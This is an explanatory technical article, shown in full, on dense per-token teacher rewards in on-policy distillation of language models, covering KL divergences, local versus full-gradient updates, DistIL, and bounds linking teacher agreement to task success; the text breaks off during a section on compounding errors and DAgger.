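# Matching a teacher token by token and succeeding at the task: dense per-step rewards in language model training

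## Task outcomes, teacher scores and the two kinds of feedback

After a language model's initial pre-training, developers usually improve it by letting it write text and rewarding some of what it writes. The reward can arrive once, when the text is complete and someone can check the answer, or at every token (a word or piece of a word) or step, in which case it is called a dense reward. Dense rewards most often come from a stronger model, the teacher, which scores each token written by the model in training, the student. They can make training far cheaper, but they measure agreement with the teacher, which is only a proxy for the solved problem or working program the developer wants. A student can score well at nearly every token and still fail the task, especially a long one.

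In reinforcement learning, a language model is called a *policy*, a rule that gives a probability to each possible next token, given the text so far. That text, including the prompt, is the *prefix*. For an agent that edits files or searches the web, the prefix also contains whatever the tools returned. The model draws a token, appends it to the prefix, and repeats until it stops. One complete response is a *rollout*, or trajectory. The *horizon* is the number of tokens, steps or turns before the outcome is known.

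Suppose the prompt is "What is 5 + 2 × 3?" and the student writes "First add: 5 + 2 = 7. Then 7 × 3 = 21." The right answer is 11. An *outcome reward* is a single number for the whole rollout. *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) defines it in the usual way, as a terminal reward $R(x, y)$ between 0 and 1 for task success, where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the response. In this example the reward is 0. A dense reward scores each token separately. A competent teacher would give "add" a poor score, because the solution goes wrong there, and "21" a good one, because 7 × 3 is 21.

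*On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 research post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, shows this happening with real models. A small model treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and does not account for the ice melting. The teacher penalises the tokens that begin the misguided phrases but not the wrong final answer, because that answer is predictable from the text before it.

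### Measuring disagreement

The standard measure of how far apart two policies are is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which has two directions. Write $\pi_S$ for the student, $\pi_T$ for the teacher and $c$ for the prefix. The *reverse* KL averages over the tokens the student would write:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_S \,\|\, \pi_T) = \sum_v \pi_S(v \mid c)\,\log \frac{\pi_S(v \mid c)}{\pi_T(v \mid c)}$$

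The *forward* KL averages over the tokens the teacher would write:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_T \,\|\, \pi_S) = \sum_v \pi_T(v \mid c)\,\log \frac{\pi_T(v \mid c)}{\pi_S(v \mid c)}$$

Both are zero when the policies agree exactly at $c$, and positive otherwise. Suppose that after the word "First" only three tokens are possible:

| Next token | Student | Teacher | ln(student / teacher) |
|---|---|---|---|
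| multiply | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.47 |
| add | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.39 |
| check | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The reverse KL is 0.5 × (−0.47) + 0.4 × 1.39 + 0.1 × 0, or about 0.32. The forward KL is 0.8 × 0.47 + 0.1 × (−1.39) + 0.1 × 0, or about 0.24. (The unit is the nat, because the logarithm is natural.)

Reverse and forward KL differ sharply when the teacher gives a token almost no probability. If the teacher's probability for "add" is lowered to 0.001 and the difference is moved to "multiply", the reverse KL jumps to 2.10 while the forward KL rises only to 0.52. Reverse KL heavily penalizes a student for writing things the teacher would not, but penalizes it fairly lightly for neglecting some of the teacher's options. Practitioners call it mode-seeking because the student tends to settle on one of the teacher's favoured continuations.

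Many training pipelines score only the token the student wrote instead of computing the sum. The reward is the log of the ratio of the teacher's probability for that token to the student's. In the table, this reward is −1.39 for "add" and +0.47 for "multiply". Its average over the student's own choices is −0.32, the negative of the reverse KL. For a whole response, *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds up these log-ratios over all positions, since the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities.

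### Three ways to train a student

The oldest approach is imitation, or off-policy distillation. The teacher writes full solutions, and the student is trained to raise the probability of each token in them. This feedback is dense, but it covers only text the teacher wrote. If the teacher always multiplies first, the student gets no practice at continuing from "First add", and one early mistake can lead it into text less and less like its training data.

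In reinforcement learning on outcomes, the student writes the solution and a checker marks the result. The feedback applies directly to the student's own behaviour, but each rollout gets only one number, however long it is. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, the student answers 21 and the feedback marks this as wrong, but doesn't show whether the mistake was in the order of operations or the arithmetic.

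On-policy distillation (OPD) takes the student's own rollouts and has the teacher score every token in them.

| Method | Who writes the text | How often feedback comes |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the teacher's texts | Teacher | Every token |
| Reinforcement learning on outcomes | Student | Once per rollout |
| On-policy distillation | Student | Every token |

In Thinking Machines Lab's version, the student samples rollouts and records the log-probability it gave to each token. The teacher then computes its own log-probabilities for the same tokens in a single forward pass. The difference between the two becomes each token's reward, which is used in an ordinary reinforcement learning update. Scoring takes relatively little compute because the teacher doesn't generate any text, and developers don't need to train a separate scoring model, such as the process reward models used to score steps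 of reasoning. Each token's score depends only on the text up to that token, so training can save compute by using unfinished rollouts, but the training signal contains no information about whether the student solved the problem.

Thinking Machines Lab traces the idea to DAgger, a 2010 algorithm in which an expert labels the situations that the learner itself gets into, and to two 2023 papers on language models, one by Agarwal and colleagues and one by Gu and colleagues.

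### The efficiency results of 2025

Thinking Machines Lab took its inspiration from one comparison in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of openly available models. The comparison covered reinforcement learning and OPD, both applied to mathematics and coding questions. Both methods started from the same 8-billion-parameter student, already distilled off-policy, which scored 55.0% on AIME'24, a set of thirty competition mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while OPD raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. OPD also scored higher on the other benchmarks in the comparison, for instance 60.3% against 52.9% on LiveCodeBench, a test of programming.

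The team also saw a gain in exploration, measured as the share of problems that the student solved at least once in 64 attempts. After distillation, this share rose from 90.0% to 93.3% on AIME'24 and from 83.3% to 86.7% on AIME'25. It did not change after reinforcement learning. Each set has only thirty problems, so each gain is one extra problem and the evidence for better exploration is weak.

More importantly, the 1,800 hours behind the tenfold saving don't include training the teacher. The Qwen3 flagships, which served as teachers, got their reasoning ability partly through reinforcement learning. The comparison shows that copying a capable policy takes much less compute than finding one. This finding is more useful to someone who already has the teacher than to someone who wants to surpass it.

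Thinking Machines Lab got similar results in its own experiments. Its student model scored 60% on AIME'24 after imitation training on 400,000 prompts, and about 150 steps of OPD raised the score to 70%. The company estimated that reaching 70% through further imitation would take 9 to 30 times as much compute, depending on whether the compute used to generate the teacher's texts is counted, though it extrapolated the imitation figure from a trend.

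In a second, cleaner experiment, the company trained a base model by reinforcement learning, then used the result as the teacher for the original base model. The student matched the teacher's AIME score in under 10 update steps, compared with 70 for reinforcement learning, and the reverse KL fell almost to zero. The company attributes this to reinforcement learning supplying a fixed number of bits of information per rollout, while distillation supplies a number that grows with the rollout's length. It also suggests that reinforcement learning uses most of its compute on search, which a student can skip once the strategy is known. Both points seem right, but the extra information is about the teacher, and how much of it is relevant to the task depends on the teacher and the prefix.

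### Who adopted the method

By 2026 OPD had become a common late stage in training large models. Developers mostly used it to combine the skills of several specialist models in one model, rather than to shrink a big model into a small one. They train the specialists separately in mathematics, coding, search and other domains. Further training in one domain tends to damage a model's skills in another. In multi-teacher OPD, the student generates a rollout for a task and the specialist in that domain scores it.

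*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes this pipeline for a model of 1.6 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-AI trains each expert on its domain, partly by reinforcement learning, and then merges the experts into one student with a reverse KL loss. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4 had more than ten teachers. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging five experts, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes merging two. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA also used an earlier checkpoint of the student as a teacher, to protect skills that no expert covered (*Branch and Consolidate*, 2026).

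The recipes differ in ways that affect what one can conclude from them. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) combines twelve specialists into one model, with the divergence from the teacher as the entire training objective. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a 309-billion-parameter model whose training by default adds an outcome-based term to the teacher's per-token score, so any success of that model is weaker evidence for dense rewards on their own. *Micius-Flash* (2026) applies a forward KL loss to the student's own rollouts, which shows that the direction of the divergence can be chosen separately from whether the student or the teacher generates the text.

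The MiMo developers also compared the student with its best teacher on each benchmark. On AIME 2025, the student scored 94.1 and the teacher 93.9. On SWE-Bench Verified, where an agent repairs real software over many turns, the student improved from 67.8 to 73.4, against the teacher's 74.2. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, it improved from 42.5 to 45.4, closing about a third of the gap to the teacher's 51.7. Both of these last two are long agentic tasks, so a long horizon did not prevent the student from nearly matching its teacher on SWE-Bench Verified.

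The method's teachers usually share an origin with the student. *MOPD* (2026), a follow-up study, replaced the mathematics teacher with a stronger model of a different origin, and training became progressively unstable. With one variant of the loss, training collapsed around step 18.

### Where a shortfall can come from

There is one case in which agreement with the teacher settles the question of success. Suppose the student's probabilities equal the teacher's at every prefix the student can reach. Then the two choose the first token with the same probabilities, so they reach the same second prefixes equally often, choose the next token with the same probabilities there, and so on to the end. Every complete response $y$ is equally likely under both policies. The success rate is an average over complete responses,

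$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,R(x, y),$$

so it must be the same for both. The horizon makes no difference. The argument does require that student and teacher see the same information, sample in the same way and act in the same environment. It also runs in one direction only: a student can differ from its teacher and do just as well, or better.

If a student trained this way fails the task too often, the simplest possible explanation is that it cannot fully match the teacher. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) demonstrates this in a synthetic setting. When four student models had to learn a skill, the reverse KL fell toward zero and exact-match accuracy passed 95% in all of them. When the answers depended on facts the students had never seen, accuracy stayed at or below about 30% and the reverse KL levelled off above zero. The remaining disagreement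 was mostly at the positions where a missing fact decided the answer.

The update may ignore how a token affects what comes later. Thinking Machines Lab credits each token only with its own score, having tried including later scores and seen no improvement in practice. Suppose the teacher is equally likely to do a sum in one line or in several. The update then encourages both openings equally, even if the student regularly gets the one-line version wrong.

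The teacher's scores may also mislead on text that the teacher would rarely produce. Fu and colleagues show a student stuck in a repetition loop while the teacher keeps giving high probability to the repeated tokens. After several repetitions, another one is the likely continuation, so the student gets little or no penalty for it.

These causes overlap, because if the student and teacher succeed at different rates, their next-token distributions must differ at some reachable prefix. Distinguishing the causes is still useful, because longer training may fix one without helping another.

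A student that matches its teacher perfectly also reproduces the teacher's mistakes. Thinking Machines Lab calls the reverse KL "unhackable" in the sense that a low value always means behaviour that is desirable from the teacher's point of view, but that behaviour can still fail the task. The teacher in the table above chooses to add first one time in ten, and a student that copies it exactly will make the same mistake equally often, with a reverse KL of zero.

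## What the per-token update optimises and what it leaves out

On-policy distillation is meant to minimise the reverse KL between the student's and the teacher's distributions over whole responses. The update most developers run improves only the choice of the next token at each prefix. It treats the prefixes as given, so it leaves out how each token affects the prefixes that come after it.

### From whole responses to single tokens

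For a response $y$ of $T$ tokens, where $c_t$ is the prefix before token $y_t$, the log-ratios of the single tokens add up to that of the whole response:

$$\ln\frac{\pi_S(y\mid x)}{\pi_T(y\mid x)}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}k_t,\qquad k_t=\ln\frac{\pi_S(y_t\mid c_t)}{\pi_T(y_t\mid c_t)}.$$

Here $k_t$ is the per-token reward with its sign reversed, so it works as a cost. It is positive where the student likes its token more than the teacher does. Averaging over the student's rollouts gives the reverse KL of whole responses:

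$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_S(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid x)\big)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_S}\Big[\sum_t k_t\Big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_S}\Big[\sum_t d(c_t)\Big],$$

where $d(c)$ is the reverse KL between the two next-token distributions at prefix $c$. The last step holds because $k_t$, averaged over the tokens the student might write at $c_t$, is exactly $d(c_t)$.

This total is still exact. In a blog version of their paper, Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out that minimising it is itself a reinforcement learning problem. The reward is the teacher's log-probability for what the student writes, plus a bonus for keeping the student's choices varied. As in any such problem, early actions affect which situations come up later.

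The student's parameters $\theta$ therefore enter the total in two places. They set the disagreement $d(c_t)$ at each prefix, and they set how often the student arrives at that prefix. The product rule gives one term for each:

$$\nabla_\theta D_{\text{KL}}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\nabla_\theta\, d(c_t)\Big]}_{\text{local term}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_S(y_t\mid c_t)\sum_{u>t}d(c_u)\Big]}_{\text{future term}}.$$

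The factor $\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_S(y_t\mid c_t)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes the token $y_t$ more likely. The future term multiplies this factor by all the disagreement that comes after $y_t$. Training moves against the gradient, so a token that tends to lead into disagreement becomes less likely, even if the teacher and student agree on the token itself. *GR-OPD* (2026) credits this split to MiniLLM, the early distillation paper by Gu and colleagues.

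With sampled tokens, the same gradient takes a more compact form:

$$\nabla_\theta D_{\text{KL}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_S(y_t\mid c_t)\sum_{u\ge t}k_u\Big].$$

The terms before position $t$ drop out because $y_t$ cannot change them. Formally, the next-token probabilities at a prefix sum to 1, so the directions that raise each of them cancel on average. The inner sum is the return-to-go with its sign reversed.

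Common practice is to keep $k_t$ and drop the rest of the inner sum. *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) calls the resulting update a "token-local" semi-gradient because it treats the sampled prefixes as fixed. It is a correct estimate of the local term but, in general, a biased estimate of the full gradient. Some developers compare student and teacher over the whole vocabulary at each prefix instead of only on the sampled token. This removes some noise from the local term but does not restore the future term.

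In the earlier arithmetic example, the student writes "multiply", "add" and "check" with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Suppose the student can expect only 0.1 nats of further disagreement with the teacher after "multiply" or "add", but after "check" it rereads the question repeatedly and accumulates 2 nats. If the student can adjust each probability freely, an update lowers the probability of tokens whose disagreement is above the average for that prefix and raises the probability of those below it. That average is 0.32 nats if only the token's own disagreement counts, and 0.61 nats if later disagreement is included.

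| Next token | Own cost | Own cost minus average | Later disagreement | Total cost minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| multiply | −0.47 | −0.79 | 0.1 | −0.98 |
| add | 1.39 | 1.07 | 0.1 | 0.88 |
| check | 0 | −0.32 | 2.0 | 1.39 |

The local update makes "check" slightly more likely, because the teacher writes it as often as the student does, but the full gradient makes it less likely. For each of "multiply" and "add", the local update and the full gradient shift the probability in the same direction.

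### Why developers drop the future term

The two updates are the ends of a scale. Fu and colleagues write the general version with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which shrinks the weight of a cost the further away it lies:

$$\hat g_\gamma=\sum_t\Big(\sum_{u\ge t}\gamma^{\,u-t}k_u\Big)\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_S(y_t\mid c_t).$$

When the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0, the update for each token counts only the disagreement with the teacher at that token. At $\gamma=1$, it also counts all later disagreements in full. At $\gamma=0.99$, a disagreement 100 tokens later has about 37% of its full weight.

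Thinking Machines Lab uses a discount of zero. Its code sets each token's advantage to the negative of that token's log-ratio. This is a loose use of the term, since an advantage in reinforcement learning normally covers everything that follows an action. The company saw no gain from larger discounts, though it acknowledges in a side note that they are "more mathematically correct".

*Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) describes a separate test with the same outcome. It credited each token with later reverse KL at discounts of 0.99, 0.995, 0.999 and 0.9999, using a 1.5-billion-parameter student, and found no setting that beat the local update on AIME'24. At 0.995 and 0.999 the student's entropy collapsed, meaning that it put nearly all its probability on single tokens, and its scores fell badly. The paper suggests that noise from hundreds of later tokens swamps the signal about the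 current one. This is plausible but can't be the whole story, because that kind of noise should be worst at 0.9999, which is not among the settings it reports as collapsing. (The sweep varied a second decay parameter too, which makes the pattern harder to read.)

The theoretical case for the local update is also about noise. Fu and colleagues assume that each log-ratio has size at most $B$ and each vector $\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_S(y_t\mid c_t)$ has length at most $G$. The local estimate adds $T$ products, each of size at most $BG$, so its length is at most $TBG$ and its variance at most $T^2B^2G^2$. The sequence-level estimate multiplies a sum of $T$ log-ratios by a sum of $T$ vectors, so its length is at most $T^2BG$ and its variance at most $T^4B^2G^2$. The second variance bound is larger by a factor of $T^2$, which is a hundred million for a response of 10,000 tokens.

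These are upper bounds, and the variances in real training should be far lower. The $T^4$ bound is reached only if every log-ratio is as large as possible with the same sign and every vector points the same way. If the log-ratios were independent noise around zero, the variances would grow roughly as $T$ and $T^2$, a gap of a factor of $T$, which is still large for long responses. The bounds also leave out baselines, the standard remedy in reinforcement learning, which subtract the return expected at a prefix and so remove some of the noise without adding bias. The argument therefore shows that estimates of future credit can have very high variance, but gives little indication of how high it is for a given model. Variance is also a different kind of error from the local update's bias, which more rollouts cannot remove.

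Fu and colleagues support the bounds with a toy experiment in which a network of about 4,000 parameters moves a point along a line. In one task the point starts at +2 and should reach −3, and in the other it starts at −2 and should reach +3. They trained a teacher for each task by reinforcement learning, then distilled both into one student at discount factors of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, with three random seeds. They estimated gradient variance by splitting each batch of 64 trajectories into eight parts and comparing the gradients.

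At a discount of 0, the student consistently moved toward the target in both tasks. At 0.5 it did much the same, with more scatter, and at 1 it often drifted away and settled in the wrong region. In several runs, the variance at 0.75 or 1 stayed ten to thousands of times higher than at the smaller discounts.

This is good evidence that the noise is real and can ruin training. It is weaker evidence that the future term can be dropped, because that term hardly matters in this task. The student is told which task it faces, and a competent teacher steps toward the target from every position, so a student that matches the teacher one step at a time will reach the target.

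### A first choice that never moves

Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, construct a problem where the future term matters. It has two steps and three tokens, *a*, *b* and *c*. The reward is 1 if the first token is *b* and 0 otherwise.

The teacher picks its first token uniformly. After *b* or *c* it picks uniformly again. After *a*, it gives the three tokens probabilities of about 0.25, 0.73 and 0.02.

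The student has only two adjustable numbers. One sets $p$, the probability that its first token is *a*, and the other sets $q$, the probability that it writes *a* again after an initial *a*. In both cases, *b* and *c* split the remaining probability equally. After *b* or *c*, the student always picks the next token uniformly at random. Both $p$ and $q$ start at 1/3.

So the student initially agrees exactly with the teacher except after an initial *a*. There it must treat *b* and *c* alike, while the teacher gives *b* a much higher probability. The disagreement is smallest at $q=1/2$, where it is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats, down from 0.75 at the start.

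The total reverse KL is

$$K(p)+p\,D(q),$$

where $K(p)$ is the disagreement over the first token and $D(q)$ the disagreement after an initial *a*. The local update differentiates $K(p)$ but holds the factor $p$ in front of $D(q)$ fixed, since that factor is part of the prefix distribution. At $p=1/3$ the first-token disagreement is zero and already at its minimum, so its slope is zero. The local update adjusts $q$ to 1/2 and never touches $p$, however long training runs. The student writes *b* first a third of the time, for an expected reward of 1/3.

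The full gradient also counts $D(q)$ against $p$. The slope with respect to $p$ is positive at the start, so training lowers $p$. With $D=\ln 2$, the total reaches its minimum where

$$\ln\frac{2p}{1-p}+\ln 2=0,$$

that is, at $p=1/5$. The student accepts a little disagreement on the first token in order to visit the troublesome branch less often. Its total reverse KL falls from 0.23 to 0.18 nats, and *b* now comes first with probability 2/5, for an expected reward of 2/5.

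The example depends on the student being unable to match the teacher. If it could copy the teacher's preferences after *a*, then $D$ would fall to zero there, the full gradient would no longer move $p$ away from $1/3$, and both methods would end at the same policy. More generally, if a student can match the teacher at every prefix, the teacher's policy is the best one under both updates, and the cut affects only the path of training. In practice, students are often much smaller than their teachers and some disagreement usually remains, so the relevant case is the one where the student cannot match the teacher.

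The teacher earns only 1/3, so the full gradient produces a policy that earns more than the teacher it imitates, because the reward happens to lie on a branch that is easy to imitate. If the reward were on *a* instead, the same calculation would give 1/3 for the local update and 1/5 for the full gradient. The example shows that local updates can miss the policy with the lowest sequence-level divergence, but not that this policy generally earns more. Elsewhere in the paper, Agrawal and colleagues prove that even a small step toward a better teacher can lower the reward.

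### The best next token depends on every continuation

The numbers in the counterexample follow from a more general rule. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) proves that the sequence-level gradient is equivalent to a local reverse KL gradient with an altered teacher. If $F(c,v)$ is the expected disagreement after the student writes $v$ at prefix $c$, the altered teacher is

$$\tilde\pi_T(v\mid c)\;\propto\;\pi_T(v\mid c)\,e^{-F(c,v)}.$$

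In Agrawal and colleagues' problem, the teacher gives each of the three possible first tokens a probability of 1/3. A disagreement of $\ln 2$ after *a* halves that token's weight, so the three weights are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 2 and the probabilities become 1/5, 2/5 and 2/5. In the arithmetic example, the altered teacher gives "check" a probability of 1.6% instead of 10%.

The paper calls this a "future agreement bias". Avoiding later disagreement is sensible when the student would otherwise start on a method it can't carry out. For instance, it might learn to do a sum in several lines because it tends to get the one-line version wrong. But low disagreement doesn't always mean the student is succeeding at the task. In a repetition loop of the kind that Fu and colleagues documented, the teacher agrees with nearly every token, so credit for later agreement could favour the tokens that lead into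 the loop. Every extra token also adds some expected disagreement, so the sequence-level gradient tends to favour stopping early. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* adds that later log-ratios increase variance and may also be less reliable as feedback.

A theorem by Di, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation*, gives the exact optimum when the obstacle lies with the teachers. They allow the student to represent any policy at all, but ask it to minimise its average reverse KL from several teachers $\pi_i$ with weights $w_i$ that sum to 1. If the teachers differ, no student can match them all. Define the combined score of a token as the weighted geometric mean of the teachers' probabilities,

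$$g(v\mid c)=\prod_i \pi_i(v\mid c)^{w_i}.$$

The best student then has next-token probabilities

$$\pi^*(v\mid c)=\frac{g(v\mid c)\,V(c,v)}{V(c)},\qquad V(c)=\sum_v g(v\mid c)\,V(c,v),$$

where $(c,v)$ is the prefix after adding $v$, and $V=1$ at the end of the response. To find $V$ after some token, one has to work backward from every possible ending. Written out, it is a sum over all continuations of the product of their combined scores. A student that knows $g$ perfectly at the current prefix still doesn't know the right probabilities there.

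The negative logarithm of $V$ is the smallest average disagreement that any student could achieve from that point on. So the optimal policy discounts each token by the disagreement that token makes unavoidable, just as the altered teacher does. With a single teacher, $g$ is the teacher's own distribution and sums to 1 at every prefix, so $V$ is 1 everywhere and the best student copies the teacher token by token.

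Di and colleagues show that this can go wrong over long horizons. In their example, responses consist of *a*'s and *b*'s, and the right first token is *a*. One teacher, an expert with weight 0.9, chooses *a* first with probability 0.99. After an initial *a*, it keeps choosing *a* with probability 0.99, but after an initial *b*, it chooses each token with probability 0.5. A second teacher, with weight 0.1, always chooses each token with probability 0.5. The teachers therefore disagree at every position after an initial *a* and agree at every position after an initial *b*.

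The formula gives the optimal student a 98% chance of starting with *a* when the response is one token long. The chance falls to about 85% at 40 tokens, and from 68 tokens on, the student is more likely to start with *b*. Neither teacher's probabilities have changed, but the small penalty for disagreement after *a* adds up over the response until it outweighs the high probability the expert gives *a* as the first token.

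The local update does better here because it omits the future term, an omission that hurts in Agrawal and colleagues' problem. Its target at each prefix is the combined scores rescaled to sum to 1, so it would choose *a* first about 98% of the time at any length.

Di and colleagues suggest that the reversal may explain why on-policy distillation has trouble with long responses. This explanation applies only when training optimises the sequence-level target, which an update with a discount of zero does not do. It also requires at least two sources of guidance on the same prompt. In pipelines that send each prompt to one specialist, $V$ stays at 1 unless the developers also penalise the student for leaving its starting policy, which then counts as a second teacher in the theorem.

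### DistIL: an attempt to restore the future term

Agrawal and colleagues respond to their own counterexample with DistIL (distributional imitation learning). They designed it for a privileged teacher, which is the same model as the student, or a slightly older copy, but also sees a successful solution, an error log or a reference answer.

It replaces the reverse KL at each prefix with the forward cross-entropy,

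$$H^{\times}(\pi_T,\pi_S)=-\sum_v\pi_T(v\mid c)\ln\pi_S(v\mid c),$$

still on text that the student wrote. The local part of the update then raises each token's log-probability in proportion to the teacher's probability for it. A developer can estimate this from the teacher's samples alone, which allows for teachers that don't reveal their probabilities. DistIL also restores the future term, so each token gets credit or blame for the cross-entropy at later prefixes.

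The team used undergraduate science questions to compare it with GRPO, a standard algorithm for reinforcement learning on outcomes, and SDPO, a self-distillation method that uses local reverse KL updates. The table gives each method's best score within five hours on four GPUs, averaged over 16 attempts per question and four subjects.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Olmo3-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.5 | 28.4 |
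| GRPO, fresh rollouts | 62.7 | 60.9 |
| GRPO, older rollouts reused | 71.1 | 62.7 |
| SDPO | 73.0 | 68.8 |
| DistIL | 76.1 | 71.9 |

About two thirds of DistIL's lead over SDPO with Qwen3-8B comes from physics. In materials science, GRPO with reused rollouts scored 77.1 and DistIL scored 76.2. DistIL solved 48.2% of LiveCodeBench programming problems, compared with 46.7% for SDPO and 40.5% for GRPO.

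The mathematics experiment used 738 training problems, each of which a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had failed in all 512 attempts. GRPO learned nothing from them because it learns from differences in outcome between rollouts, and there were none. DistIL, which had access to the reference solutions, raised the 4-billion-parameter student's average on AIME'25 from 50.3 to 55.3. The next-best method, another form of self-distillation, reached 51.5. With an 8-billion-parameter student, DistIL's lead was smaller (71.1 against 69.7), and on AIME'24 SDPO scored half a point higher than DistIL.

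These gains are fairly consistent, but most of the comparisons change the loss and the credit assignment together. In one experiment, on materials science, the team separated the two by running DistIL with and without the future term. The version with the term scored higher throughout training and varied less. The team calls full credit assignment the key driver of DistIL's performance. I think that claim is too strong, because the test covers only one subject, and it's the one where DistIL's overall lead over SDPO is smallest for Qwen3-8B.

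Agrawal and colleagues prove that a small DistIL step improves the reward whenever the teacher is better than the student, but the proof holds the distribution of prefixes fixed. It therefore supports the switch to cross-entropy but doesn't cover the future term, whose purpose is to change that distribution. Cross-entropy also makes the future term harder to interpret, because it equals the forward KL plus the teacher's own entropy. A student that matches its teacher perfectly would still be penalised for reaching prefixes where the teacher's entropy is high, even if several continuations there are equally good.

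DistIL does not follow its own gradient exactly either. It divides the later cross-entropy by the number of tokens remaining, so that long responses are not penalised merely for their length. This may be why it trains stably where the discounted sums in *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* did not, since an average does not grow just because there are more tokens. The two studies also differ in their teachers, losses and tasks, so the averaging is only one possible explanation. A direct test would run both versions of the future term on the same long mathematics problems with the same teacher.

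## What closeness to a teacher guarantees about success

If a student's reverse KL from its teacher is small over whole responses, the student must succeed nearly as often as the teacher, whichever update produced it. The guarantee depends on the total divergence over a response, so the same average divergence per token gives a weaker guarantee as responses get longer.

The student gives each complete response $y$ a probability $P_S(y)$, and the teacher gives it $P_T(y)$. The total variation distance between the two policies is half the sum of the absolute differences, $\tfrac12\sum_y|P_S(y)-P_T(y)|$. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of responses. The correct responses are one such set, so the success rates can't differ by more than this distance. If a task gives partial credit, the expected rewards can't differ by more than this distance either,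 as long as every reward lies between 0 and 1.

Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, says that the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. For whole responses, that divergence is the expected sum of the per-token divergences $d(c_t)$, so

$$|J(\pi_S)-J(\pi_T)|\;\le\;\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_S}\Big[\sum_t d(c_t)\Big]}.$$

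Suppose the student averages 0.0001 nats of divergence per token, which is very close agreement.

| Tokens | Total divergence | Bound on the difference in success |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 30,000 | 3 | 1.22 (empty) |

Success rates never differ by more than 1, so the first bound rules nothing out beyond 20,000 tokens. A different inequality limits the difference to $\sqrt{1-e^{-K}}$, where $K$ is the total divergence. This limit is always below 1, but at 3 nats it still allows a difference of 0.97. To keep the first bound at 0.22 for 30,000 tokens, the student would need an average divergence of about 0.000003 nats per token.

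Wei, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Compatibility Matters*, prove a related bound that takes a square root at each position and adds the results. When the disagreement is spread evenly, their bound is much weaker than the bound with a single square root, and at 0.0001 nats per token it is uninformative after 142 tokens. It can be stronger when the disagreement is large but rare. If the only disagreement is 2 nats at a prefix that the student reaches once in a hundred attempts, their bound is 0.01, while the bound with a single square root is 0.1.

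### Equal divergence, unequal harm

How much success the student really loses depends on where it disagrees. Suppose a problem has one decisive position, where the right token leads to a correct answer and the wrong one to failure. The teacher picks the right token with probability 0.99 and the student with probability 0.5, and they agree everywhere else. The divergence is

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.99}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.01}\approx 1.61\text{ nats}.$$

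If the student succeeds 50% of the time and the teacher 99%, the student's KL divergence from the teacher can still be as low as 0.00016 nats per token, averaged over a response of 10,000 tokens.

Suppose the choice at that position is between "so" and "therefore", with the same probabilities. The divergence is again 1.61 nats, but the student's success rate does not fall. Another student could spread 1.61 nats over a hundred harmless choices of wording. The bound is 0.90 in all these cases, because it depends only on the total divergence.

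Total variation is the same in both directions, so the forward KL also gives a valid bound. At the decisive position, the forward KL is 0.64 nats, which limits the loss to 0.56, fairly close to the true loss of 0.49. But the bound is also 0.56 for "so" and "therefore", so switching to the forward KL doesn't solve the problem.

The *performance difference lemma*, which Wei and colleagues take from earlier work on reinforcement learning, gives the exact loss. Let $Q(c,v)$ be the expected reward if the next token after prefix $c$ is $v$ and the teacher writes everything after it. Let $V(c)$ be the expected reward if the teacher also chooses the next token. The teacher's advantage for $v$ is $A(c,v)=Q(c,v)-V(c)$, and

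$$J(\pi_T)-J(\pi_S)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_S}\Big[\sum_t A(c_t,y_t)\Big].$$

To see why, suppose the student writes the first few tokens of a response and the teacher writes the rest. Moving the handover one token later changes the expected reward by the average advantage of the student's choice of that token. As the handover moves from the start of the response to the end, these changes add up to the difference in expected reward between teacher and student.

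At the decisive position, $V$ is 0.99. The right token has an advantage of 0.01 and the wrong one −0.99. The student's average advantage is −0.49, which equals the drop in its success rate. "So" and "therefore" both have an advantage of zero. A good teacher tends to avoid tokens that lead to failure, so the log-ratio used as a dense reward often carries some information about the advantage, but the teacher also avoids some words only for style.

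### Compounding errors and DAgger

Robotics researchers studied the effect of long horizons on imitation well before language models made it prominent. If a self-driving car drifts toward the edge of the road, where the expert it learned from never drove, it has no examples of how to get back, so one mistake can lead to many more.

Ross and Bagnell quantified this in 2010. Suppose each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, and the learner departs from the expert's choice with average probability $\epsilon$ in the situations the expert visits. Over $T$ steps, the learner's total penalty can exceed the expert's by up to $T^2\epsilon$, because the learner departs from the expert's path an expected $T\epsilon$ times, and each departure can add up to $T$ to the total.

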